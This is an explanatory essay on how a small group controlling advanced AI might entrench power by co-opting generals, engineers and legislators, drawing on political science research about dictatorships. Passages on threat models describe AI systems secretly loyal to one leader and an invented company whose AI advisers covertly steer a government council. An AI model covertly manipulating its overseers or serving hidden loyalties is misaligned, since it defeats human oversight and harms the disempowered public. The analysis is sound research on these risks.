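# How elites empowered by AI might keep power through co-optation rather than repression

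## What is co-optation, and why might it matter if a few people control advanced AI?

Co-optation means giving potential opponents benefits or positions so that they have a stake in keeping the current leaders in power. For example, a president who fears a popular general might make him minister of defence. Political scientists have studied co-optation mostly in dictatorships and single-party states, where rulers use it alongside police and prisons. It matters for artificial intelligence because very few people may end up controlling the most capable systems, and everyone else would then depend on somebody being willing to stop them.

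Suppose that a head of government and the executives of one company together control the strongest AI in the world. A few hundred generals, judges, legislators and data centre engineers could still obstruct them. Instead of arresting these people, the leaders reward them. The engineers receive shares, the general gets a larger command, and a wavering legislator gets an AI system that will run her next campaign better than any rival can run theirs. Resisting might end a career and would probably fail if the others didn't join in, while accepting has no immediate downside.

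*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions offers like the legislator's, with money and superhuman AI help with re-election used to win over individual members of Congress. AI companies already give insiders very large rewards for ordinary commercial reasons, since shares are normal pay in the industry. When the AI developer Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, according to a chart reproduced in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). That is about $82 million per person, though the founders' stakes pull the average up. Shares are a flawed means of control, however, because an employee who has sold hers can afford to quit.

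Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the economic, administrative and military work that now needs people. It could give rulers far more to hand out, but also leave them with fewer people whose cooperation is worth rewarding.

### Co-optation, repression, legitimation, patronage

Repression makes opposition harder or riskier through violence, imprisonment, surveillance or bans. Syria in 2011 went from co-optation to repression within weeks. As the Arab uprisings spread, Bashar al-Asad's government froze electricity prices, increased heating-oil subsidies and raised public salaries; by late April it was imprisoning activists and firing live rounds at demonstrators. The political scientist Milan Svolik uses the case in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* to illustrate the two instruments, which he treats as different in kind and more than a carrot and a stick. The Syrian pay rises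 went to a whole class of people, most of whom would never have organised anything. Co-optation in a narrower sense targets people whose opposition would matter, such as the generals and engineers above.

Legitimation means persuading people that a ruler has a right to rule, or that he rules well, so that they see obedience as proper as well as prudent. The Chinese Communist Party does this when it takes credit for lifting the country out of poverty.

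Patronage consists of jobs, contracts or favours that a patron gives at his discretion in return for political support. Chicago's Democratic machine under Mayor Richard J. Daley gave city jobs to ward workers who turned out the vote. Patronage overlaps with co-optation, and the same job can serve as either, depending on who gets it. Daley's ward workers were already on his side, but giving the same job to the leader of a tenants' revolt would have been co-optation.

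### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Bringing opponents inside can be a trick, but coalition governments do it openly, and the newcomers often get real influence. The American sociologist Philip Selznick encountered this ambiguity in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the study that established "co-optation" as a term in social science.

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency's leaders emphasised that it worked through local institutions. Selznick described co-optation as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. He found two forms of it at the TVA.

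The agency left much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby of better-off farmers. In return, local interests that might otherwise have wrecked the agency protected it. But those interests also swayed its policy on how much land around its reservoirs the public should own, and drew it into quarrels with other federal bodies, including one that helped poorer farmers. Selznick called this informal co-optation, because nobody announced it. The agency also used formal co-optation, which was visible to the public. It set up associations of local citizens, who took on duties and a share of public responsibility while administrators kept the power to decide.

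The labels are counterintuitive, because the formal arrangement shared only the appearance of power, while the informal one shared power itself. The difference would matter a great deal to a small group with advanced AI. An advisory board with no vote reassures the public without limiting the group's power. But someone who can stop the group will usually want real power in return for their support, and granting it makes them more dangerous, as when a general gets a larger command. If the group had to share decisions with several hundred such people, the result would be an oligarchy, which would still be bad, but a handful of people would no longer rule alone.

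### Whom do rulers need to win over?

Svolik divides the dangers facing a dictator into two kinds. The problem of authoritarian control is the conflict between those who rule and the much larger population they exclude from power. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is the conflict between the dictator and his allies, such as party leaders, traditional elites and the generals in charge of repression. Svolik's count of how dictators fall suggests that allies are the greater threat, although newspaper accounts focus on crowds in the capital.

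He collected every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of these 316 leaders lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally or who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so it shows how dictators are forced out, not how often. The categories also overlap. A popular uprising removed Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania in 1989, but it succeeded partly because the army refused to keep using force.

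A ruler might try to meet both dangers with force, but so far rulers have needed other people to use force for them. Soldiers strong enough to crush an uprising are also strong enough to remove the ruler who ordered them to do it. In return for their help, Svolik writes, they demand privileges, autonomy, a say in policy and, in Egypt, a complex of commercial enterprises. Tunisia's president Ben Ali kept his army small and badly equipped to avoid this dependence. Few rulers can go that far, so even a regime that governs by fear has to satisfy the people who enforce its rule.

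Svolik calls an autocracy "contested" while the dictator's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, and "established" once he has gathered so much power that they can't. Allies never removed Stalin, who died of a stroke, Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising, or Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign army. No court can enforce a dictator's bargains, so allies who let him grow too strong lose their only means of making him keep his promises. Svolik expects few ordinary dictators to become this powerful. One worry about advanced AI is that it would make it much easier for them to move from contested to established autocracy.

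Allies let a leader get that far partly because of the collective action problem: each person gains if many resist, but prefers that others bear the risk. Suppose each of a hundred officials values the leader's departure at 50 units. Each one who joins a plot raises its chance of success by one percentage point, but expects to lose 5 units, allowing for the risk of prison. If all hundred join, the plot succeeds and each comes out 45 units ahead. But an official deciding alone gains only half a unit by joining (one percent of 50), which is less than the 5 she expects to lose. If the others succeed without her, she gets the 50 anyway. She therefore doesn't join, and neither do the other 99, who face the same choice.

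Repression increases the 5 that she stands to lose by joining the plot. Co-optation adds to it any post, salary or prospects she would forfeit. This arithmetic is too simple, because real plots have tipping points. Near one, a single tank commander may change the chance of success by far more than one percentage point, which also makes him the person most worth paying.

### Who might hold the power

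Power concentration means that a small group decides major questions without effective checks. It comes in degrees, and the world is some way from the extreme. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Co-optation could help at any of these points, but it fits best with entrenchment, because that is when people who still have some leverage must decide whether to use it.

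A head of government is the most obvious candidate. He already commands the army and the police, but he is limited by the people he commands them through. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that "no dictator can rule alone," and describes how AI might let an autocrat watch his subordinates more closely or replace them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine a workforce of AI systems personally loyal to an institution's leader, and systems with secret loyalties that outsiders would struggle to detect.

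Both dangers also apply to the head of an AI company. Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders have depended on boards and senior executives much as heads of state have depended on generals and intelligence chiefs. Loyal AI could weaken either dependence. For a company leader to gain this kind of power, the company would need a large lead over its competitors. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in capability. She worries about what would happen in an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each advance speeds up the next.

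The remaining possibility is an alliance. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with an invented story in which the US government merges the country's AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. The leading company, "Apex AI", takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 its executives, together with those of a second company, could seize the council but do not need to, because their systems steer every major decision. Most of the story describes manipulation, since the other members do not know they are being steered. The founding bargain looks more like co-optation, because each side gets a share of something it might otherwise have fought over. Parliaments and elections could continue throughout. Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that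 a very small number of people might in practice end up deciding every important political question.

### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), written under a pseudonym, gives the most detailed recent estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both assumptions hold, the overall risk is about 11 or 12 percentage points plus whatever risk comes from cases where either assumption fails.

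Heads of government are involved in most of the 23 percent. The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company total only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it.

All this is one person's judgement. The ranges are wide, and nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The reasoning is more useful than the totals. The low figure for companies assumes that when a government "has the means to stop" a company, the particular officials in charge would choose to use those means.

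Rulers with advanced AI might make little use of co-optation. If they can watch everyone cheaply, they may see no reason to pay them for their support. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that many people regard AI as a breakthrough that makes repression cheaper and more precise, but argue that the technology has inherent weaknesses. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, call AI a crucial tool of repression but say it also gives activists ways to organise.

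80,000 Hours notes that leaders who were certain to stay in power forever would have no rational motive to torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. By the same logic, they would have no rational motive to reward anyone either, especially if states have served people's interests largely because they needed people, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Co-optation would then matter most before leaders were that secure, while some people could still refuse to cooperate, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

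How worrying co-optation is therefore depends on three questions. The first is how well it works in the regimes scholars have been able to study, and when it fails. The second is whether advanced AI would make rulers need it more or less. The third is whether safeguards against concentrated power would hold if the people who operate them were offered attractive rewards to ignore abuses. Only the first question has much direct evidence, and that evidence comes from rulers who needed other people to stay in power.

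## How can rewarding a few people stop many from acting together?

People who might resist a ruler usually wait to see whether others will go first, so a ruler can stop a large movement by rewarding only the few people the rest are waiting for. In the earlier example of a plot, all hundred officials faced the same choice, so none acted. Real officials differ in how many others must act before they will. One might speak out alone, while another would join only after twenty colleagues had.

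### Buying off one person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter describes such differences by each person's threshold, the number of others she must see acting before she will act herself. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Joining becomes less risky as a crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one member.

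Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with someone with threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins. He suggests that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

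Granovetter was not writing about bribery, but a ruler could raise the person with threshold 1 to threshold 2 by giving her something to lose, such as a job. The ruler wouldn't need to win her loyalty. If the job made her wait for a second rioter before joining, she would never join, because everyone else who hasn't joined is also waiting for at least two.

More generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined by one moment, F(r) will have joined by the next, and the movement stops growing where F(r) = r. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for everyone to join: for every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have thresholds of L people or fewer. In Granovetter's crowd exactly L + 1 people do, so buying off any one person is enough to break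 the condition. The table shows that other crowds are harder to stop, assuming the ruler's payments keep people out of the revolt altogether.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | What the ruler does | How many revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on to 99 | Nothing | 100 |
| The same | Buys off the person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| The same | Buys off the person with threshold 50 | 50 |
| Two people at 0, the rest from 1 to 98 | Buys off any one person | 99 |
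| Ten people at 0, the rest from 1 to 90 | Buys off any nine people | 91 |
| 0 to 99, but the person with threshold 99 drops to 1 in protest at the bribe | Buys off the person with threshold 1 | 99 |

A single bribe fails if even one other person is willing to start a revolt alone. If ten people are willing, the ruler has to bribe ten people, and to prevent any revolt at all he has to bribe those ten. Co-optation is therefore cheap only when very few people are ready to act early.

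The bribe can also fail if someone replaces the bought leader, but this is harder than it may seem. If the bribe so disgusts the person with threshold 2 that she becomes willing to act second, nobody is left to act third, and the revolt stops at two people. For it to spread to everyone else, the replacement has to be someone who would otherwise have joined last, or a newcomer from outside the crowd.

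Friendships rarely help the bribed crowd much. Granovetter's simulations let people give more weight to friends than to strangers. If friends count double, someone with a threshold of 50 percent who sees 48 of 100 people rioting, including 15 of her 20 friends, will count 63 out of 120 and join. In the crowd with the gap, friendships rarely raised the riot above five or ten people. They usually made the riot smaller in the crowd without a gap, where the most common result was a single rioter.

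All this assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them make occasional mistakes, joining a little too early or holding back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. They drew groups of 100 from a population whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. Only a quarter of the movements reached nearly everybody when people followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did within 25 rounds when people made mistakes. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten remained erratic. This suggests that buying off one person works better against a junta of ten than against a city. But people in these simulations can withdraw without penalty after joining by mistake, and an officer who joins a coup by mistake usually can't do that.

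Chance also makes it difficult to tell whether a bribe worked. Granovetter calculates what happens if crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose people have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. About 37 percent of the crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. Just over half therefore fizzle out even if the ruler bribes nobody. But a ruler who relies on luck needs it every time a crowd forms. If each crowd has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, the chance that none of ten crowds does is only 35 percent.

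### Hidden preferences

To use the method deliberately, a ruler must know who has which threshold, and he can't work that out from the average level of discontent. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve, keeping the average at 25 while varying the spread. When the thresholds were bunched closely together, almost nobody rioted. As he spread them out, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed roughly 12.2.

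It is also hard to tell what individuals think, because people who dislike their government tend to hide it. The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would reveal in a secret ballot, from the public preference she expresses openly. She chooses what to say by weighing the rewards and punishments attached to each side against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes more rewarding, and people with milder private objections switch sides. Everybody therefore has a threshold, the apparent size of the opposition at which they would switch, but until then a secret opponent behaves exactly like a supporter.

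Kuran's cases show how badly rulers can misjudge this. On the eve of the French Revolution, Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support, so he had little reason to reward the people who would soon overthrow him. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran similarly argued that before the Eastern European uprisings of 1989, people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

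He chose these revolutions because they came as a surprise. If other rulers guessed correctly and bought off the right people, there was no revolution for him to study. His cases therefore show that rulers can be ignorant, but not how often they are.

An open dissident is easy to find but may refuse a bribe, and Kuran treats party leaders as unalterably committed to their cause. The person who would be second to join a revolt might well accept a post, but nobody knows who she is, so a ruler without surveillance good enough to identify her has to guess. In Granovetter's crowd, bribing one person at random would stop the revolt at about 50 people on average. Bribing more people would help, but if a ruler is known to reward discontent, contented people have a reason to complain.

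### An offer that nobody collects

Guessing becomes unnecessary if the ruler can wait until somebody rebels and then bid for the allies they need. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, use this idea to explain how kleptocrats, rulers who run a state to enrich themselves, can survive for decades with almost no supporters. Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, who can remove him only if both agree. In each period the events run as follows:

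1. The ruler announces what he will tax from each group and what he will give it.
2. Either group may propose to remove him. If neither does, his announcement takes effect.
3. If one group proposes it, the ruler makes a new offer before the other group replies.
4. The other group either joins the rebellion, which brings permanent democracy, or sides with the ruler and receives what he has just offered.

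Invented numbers can illustrate why nobody rebels. Suppose two groups each produce 100 per period. The ruler takes 50 from each in taxes, the most he can, and keeps another 100 from oil, so each group lives on 50. Under democracy they would pay no tax and split the oil, so each would have 150. If one group rebels, the ruler offers the other a period without taxes, all of the oil money and the 50 he takes from the rebels. That group would have 250 for the period, but would go back to living on 50 in the next.

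Whether the group accepts the bribe depends on its patience. If it values each period's income at half that of the period before, 250 now and 50 in every later period is worth 300 in total, the same as 150 in every period. A less patient group takes the bribe. The other group can predict this and sees that rebelling would gain it nothing, so it stays quiet. The ruler keeps taxing both groups and never has to pay the 250.

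More patient groups can force concessions from the ruler. If they value next period at 80 percent of this one, he has to leave each of them 125, and his income falls from 200 to 50, but he stays in power. As long as he can make the last offer to a group whose consent the rebels need, the groups' patience affects how much he can steal more than whether he survives.

The effect of outside money depends on who would receive it after the ruler fell. If foreign donors gave this ruler another 100 and would stop paying once he was gone, his bribe would rise to 350, and groups that valued the next period up to two-thirds as much as this one would accept it. Oil helps him less reliably because the rebels would inherit it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that extra oil strengthens the ruler only if the groups value the next period less than half as much as this one. Income from AI would work more like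 oil if any successor could run the same data centres, because a larger income would also increase the reward for removing the ruler. It would work more like aid if the systems obeyed only him.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each group acts as one, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. The ruler can tax and reward the groups separately, as when they live in different regions or grow different crops. He always hears of a rebellion in time to respond with a new offer, which he could not do if both groups rebelled at the same moment. The loyal group never worries that he will keep the money once the danger has passed, because in the model his new offer takes effect automatically.

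A more productive group can also restrain a ruler, because it has more to gain from democracy and therefore costs more to buy off. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this may be why cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius were able to hold their governments back, but they add that a different order of moves in their model could reverse the result.

The main example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997. Nguza Karl-i-Bond opposed him in the 1960s and became his foreign minister in the 1970s. The regime sentenced Nguza to death for treason in 1977, then released him and made him prime minister in 1979. By 1981 he was in exile, where a book about the regime made him famous, and by 1985 he was Mobutu's ambassador to the United States. In the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo made members of Congress sign their own resignations when they took office. Between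 1942 and 1947 there were 139 resignations from a House of 42 deputies.

Both rulers evidently used rewards and punishments to stop people from acting together, but they used them constantly, whereas the ruler in the model never has to use either. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that adding uncertainty to the model would produce occasional punishments. An offer that never has to be paid is almost impossible to observe, since a country where it works looks much like one where nobody wants to rebel.

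### Opposition leaders in African cabinets

Rewards that rulers do give are easier to study, especially cabinet posts, because governments publish the names of their ministers. *Democratic Subversion* (Arriola, DeVaro and Meng, 2021) uses data on up to 135 presidential elections in 35 African countries between 1990 and 2016 to test whether presidents who appoint opposition politicians as ministers face a more divided opposition at the next election.

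Suppose two opposition politicians are considering a joint campaign, in which one would stand aside for the other. The one who stands aside becomes a minister only if the alliance wins, and sitting presidents usually win. If the president has a record of appointing opponents, she may do better by running alone to show how many votes she controls, then trading them for a ministry after she loses. One appointment can therefore influence politicians who have received nothing. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, co-opting one person doesn't change anyone else's threshold for joining in.

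The president also has a reason to keep his side of the bargain, because opponents can unite against him at the next election if he stops appointing them. Arriola and colleagues show that if there were only one election, he would never give an opponent a post, because he would lose the support of party colleagues who wanted it and gain nothing in return.

They counted a president as co-opting if, in the years before an election, he gave at least one full cabinet post to someone from a party that had competed against him or his party. About 62 percent of the incumbents did. They measured fragmentation by the number of presidential candidates, which averaged 8.6.

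Elections that followed the appointment of an opposition member to the cabinet had 3.9 more candidates in a simple comparison, and 1.9 more after adjusting for party strength, electoral rules, ethnic divisions, wealth and other differences. An increase of 26 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the opposition's share of cabinet seats went with 1.5 more candidates. Cameroon is the most extreme case. Paul Biya faced five opposition candidates in 1992 and won with only 40 percent of the vote. He then brought eight opposition members into his cabinet. In 2011, after many more such appointments, he faced 22 opposition candidates, and the median one won less than 1 percent of the vote.

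Co-optation may not have caused all of this, because presidents do not hand out ministries at random and may find it easier to recruit from an opposition that is already divided. But the result held when Arriola and colleagues took account of the number of candidates at the previous election, when they looked only at countries with weak party systems, and when they ignored candidates with less than 1 percent of the vote. They also estimate that unmeasured differences between the elections would have to matter 6.7 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the association. Co-optation probably had some effect, though its size is uncertain.

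A longer ballot seems to help a president stay in office. Presidents who won by less gave the opposition more cabinet seats, about 25 percent after winning 60 percent of the vote and 15 percent after winning 80 percent. Among incumbents with a below-average vote, those who appointed opponents were significantly more likely to be re-elected.

Appointing an opponent to government sometimes strengthens him. In Kenya, Raila Odinga's party gave a little over $3,000 a month to local fundraising rallies before he joined Daniel arap Moi's cabinet in 2001, and more than $5,500 a month afterwards. President Abdou Diouf of Senegal brought his rival Abdoulaye Wade into government, and later lost the 2000 presidential election to him. Weaker opponents are therefore the safest to appoint, and appointing one can still help the ruler if it persuades other opponents to run alone.

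### When followers leave a co-opted leader

A ruler who co-opts an opposition leader usually wants her followers to stay at home too, but they may desert her instead. In *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, a dissertation on 20 African non-democracies between 1990 and 2014, Grant Buckles argues that leaders who depend heavily on activists are more likely to turn down a ruler's offer, because accepting it could end their careers in the party. In a divided party, a strong activist base also encourages rivals to fight over the leadership, which makes a deal with the current leader less valuable. Using data on ministerial posts, party splits and leadership challenges, Buckles finds that well-organised parties with a second rank of leaders are more likely to resist co-optation.

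As in Granovetter's crowd, someone else can take the place of the person who was co-opted, but an organised party has prepared the replacement in advance. If a deputy takes over the party's members on the day her leader becomes a minister, the ruler has won over one politician and faces the same opposition as before. A ruler gains much more by co-opting leaders who personally control their parties, or whose followers have no other party to join.

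Many of the people who could obstruct a small group with advanced AI are not organised like a political party. A data centre engineer who accepts a large bonus has no activists to answer to, and her colleagues may never learn of it. If the engineers had a union with elected deputies, bribing its president would achieve less. But Buckles studied political parties, and a workforce may not stay as united when each member can leave for a better-paid job.

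## How do ruling parties turn careers into loyalty?

An organised opposition party can survive losing its leader because someone is waiting to take her place. Rulers can build the same kind of organisation. A ruling party recruits ambitious people when they are young, gives them work and promotes some of them years later.

In *Why Authoritarian Parties?* (2012), a chapter of *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik explains what a dictator gains from a party that he couldn't get by handing out favours himself. The party demands service early in a member's career and delivers most of the benefits late. It also controls appointments, often in companies, courts and universities as well as in government, so an ambitious person has few other ways to rise. Finally, it recruits selectively, because membership would give no advantage if everyone had it. It favours young people, who have a whole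 career to lose, and people whose views are close enough to the party's that a career will satisfy them. Committed opponents would demand too much in return for their support, so the party leaves them to the police.

A ruler who controls appointments can demote people or move them sideways as well as promote them. Baturo and Olar (2026) measured dismissals and reshuffles in autocracies, including in communist Politburos. They conclude that dictators survive by managing their elites in more mundane ways than one would expect from most accounts, which focus on conflict.

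### Serve first, get paid later

Suppose a woman joins the party at 25. For ten years she pays dues, runs evening meetings and reports on her workmates, a burden equal to 1 unit of income a year. At 35 she has a one-in-four chance of a 20-year post that pays 3 units a year more than her ordinary job. The post would bring her 60 extra units in total, so the chance of getting it is worth 15. The table shows what she would lose if the regime fell, assuming a new government would honour neither the post nor her chance of getting it.

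| Point in her career | Service she still owes | Benefits she still expects | Her loss if the regime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins at 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Age 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Age 35, before the decision | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Age 35, gets the post | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Age 35, doesn't get the post | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 45, in the post | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Retires at 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A new party member expects to gain only 5 units when she joins. Ten years later the party has promised her nothing more, but she would now lose 15 if it fell, because she has done the work and hasn't yet been rewarded. She can't recover those ten years by changing sides. Her stake is highest on the day she gets the post and shrinks as retirement approaches. If she fails to get it, she has nothing left to lose. A party therefore needs many ranks, so that people who miss one post can hope for another.

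This is cheap for the ruler. Out of 100 such members, 25 get posts, at a total cost of 1,500 units. Paying all 100 for their service each year would cost only 1,000, but the pay would just cover that year's effort, so nobody would lose anything if the government fell. Giving them the same stake in the government's survival at 35 would cost another 1,500, for a total of 2,500. Raising everyone's wages would cost far more. In a town of 10,000 workers, an extra unit a year for the same 30 years would cost 300,000, and people would receive it whether or not they did anything for the party.

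The example leaves out impatience, which makes late rewards less attractive. Lazarev (2003), in *Promotion Contracts and Support for the Soviet Regime*, works out when an ordinary worker will accept a bargain like this one. Let p be her chance of promotion, B the extra yearly income from the post, S the years of service, T the years in the post and r the rate at which she discounts the future. In this notation, she volunteers if the yearly burden of service is no greater than

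pB(1 − e^(−rT)) / (e^(rS) − 1).

With the numbers above, she would accept a burden of up to 1.5 units a year if she barely discounted the future. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the limit falls to 0.73, so she doesn't join. To recruit her, the party would have to promote more than one member in three, pay its officials better, or ask for fewer years of service.

The formula also implies that inequality helps such a regime, because a wider gap between officials and workers attracts more volunteers. Lazarev finds this pattern in party membership across the Soviet republics between 1956 and 1968. Higher wages for ordinary workers, or good jobs outside the party's control, reduce the number of volunteers.

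### The Soviet Union: posts that officials couldn't own

The Soviet Communist Party controlled appointments through a system of lists called the *nomenklatura*. Party committees at every level, from the district to Moscow, kept one list of posts that nobody could fill without their approval, such as factory director, newspaper editor and judge, and another of people they considered suitable. The state owned almost all productive property, so there were few other ways to become rich. Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who moved to the West, remarked that nobody would have a career without a party card, though having one didn't guarantee success.

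New recruits began as candidates on probation. They kept their ordinary jobs, paid dues and supervised their fellow workers. Lazarev cites a 1970s Soviet sociological review that describes a typical rise from foreman to engineering student to head of planning at a large enterprise, and then into senior management or the party bureaucracy. About 80 percent of party officials at the time had followed this path.

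An official's privileges came with his post. He couldn't sell them or leave them to his children, and he lost most of them when he retired. This tied him to the regime, but it also gave him a strong reason to stay in office, and each official who stayed left one fewer vacancy for the people who had been promised promotion. In Lazarev's account, officials had to choose between higher incomes, which came from the efforts of eager activists, and longer careers.

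Lazarev judges how well this bargain worked by the number of candidates rather than total membership. Total membership grew, with some interruptions, to about a tenth of Soviet adults in the late 1980s. But recruitment of candidates, which was high and erratic under Stalin, later settled at a lower level and then declined, approaching zero in the regime's last years.

By then officials had an alternative. If state property became private, they could own it, pass it on to their children and never have to make way for anybody. Lazarev interprets the peaceful end of the regime in 1991 as a decision by officials and activists not to renew their bargain. A single collapse can't confirm this, and he accepts that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms mattered as the immediate trigger. But his account fits a wider pattern described in Svolik's chapter. Former party elites often kept economic and political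 influence after their regimes became democratic, so many of them had less to lose than the woman in the table.

### Mexico: a new president every six years

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico under various names from 1929 to 2000, and its officials made way for their successors. From 1934, every president left office after one six-year term.

Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, explains what a ruler gains from such an arrangement. She describes a game between a dictator and a possible rival:

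1. The rival decides whether to build a conspiracy, for example by making allies in the army.
2. The dictator decides whether to give him anything.
3. The rival decides whether to rebel.

Immediate payments don't make loyalty worthwhile, because a dictator gains nothing by paying a rival who hasn't conspired and so is harmless. They also don't stop the most dangerous rivals, who have conspired and are strong enough to win, because those rivals can take the money and rebel anyway.

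Magaloni argues that a dictator should let a party decide who gets which post, provided its members expect the party to last. Loyal members then have a chance of getting an office later, and a better one after that. The dictator can still purge people who become too powerful, but if he does it too often, the others will conclude that they are safer conspiring against him.

In the late 1920s Plutarco Elías Calles, the outgoing president, had to reach a settlement with other revolutionary generals who commanded their own armed followers. His ally Álvaro Obregón had the constitution changed so that he could be president again. Obregón won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Calles promised not to seek another term and founded the party in 1929.

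A presidency is less worth fighting for if nobody can keep it for life. Suppose a general has a 30 percent chance of seizing it. If he could hold it for life, and that is worth 100 units to him, the attempt is worth 30, and a governorship worth 20 won't satisfy him. If he could hold it for only six years, and that is worth 60, the attempt is worth 18, and he takes the governorship. This works only if he believes that he, too, would have to leave after six years. Calles left office but still dominated the next three presidents. The fourth, Lázaro Cárdenas, sent him into exile in 1936.

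From 1933, Mexico's ban on re-election also stopped members of Congress from serving consecutive terms. A deputy who wanted another job in three years' time therefore had more reason to please the party leaders who could give him one than the voters who had elected him. Roger Hansen, who studied Mexican politics in the 1960s and 1970s, thought this movement between jobs did more to hold the regime together than its policies did.

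Rotation didn't satisfy everybody. Magaloni notes that the most powerful contenders each had to believe they had a good chance of becoming the next president, and only one of them could. Unlike countries where the ruling party bans all others, Mexico allowed opposition parties, so a disappointed politician could leave the PRI and run against it. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of a former president, did this in 1988 and officially won about 31 percent of the vote, in a count that many Mexicans considered fraudulent. Magaloni argues that the option to leave gives senior party members more bargaining power, because the ruler must offer them more to prevent a split.

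### China: students and entrepreneurs

The Chinese Communist Party still recruits on a very large scale. By the party's own figures, it had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025, about 1 million more than a year earlier (Cao 2026, *CPC membership reaches over 101 million*). More than 2.08 million people joined during the year. About two in five of them (822,000) were students, and 84 percent were 35 or younger. This fits Svolik's account, since a 20-year-old can expect decades of possible promotions.

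The party is still selective. Members made up 7.1 percent of the population at the end of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *CPC Membership Surpasses 100 Million... 7.1% of Total Population* (2025), and 57.6 percent of them had a college education. Under recruitment rules from 2014, applicants spent at least a year under observation as "activists" and another year on probation. Many students put up with this because membership helps them get jobs in government and state-owned companies. The party also has obvious reason to worry about students, since they led the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

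Entrepreneurs are harder to fit into a career ladder because they can become rich without a party post. The Chinese Communist Party barred private business owners from joining in 1989, and its leader Jiang Zemin proposed admitting them in 2001. Many were already members by then. The political scientist Bruce Dickson surveyed private entrepreneurs for *Red Capitalists in China* (2003) and found that most of the party members among them had joined before going into business. Jiang's proposal therefore helped the party keep existing members as well as attract new ones.

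The party can offer business owners easier access to loans, licences and officials, and can take it away. In 2018 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, identified Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, as a party member. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted his company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history.

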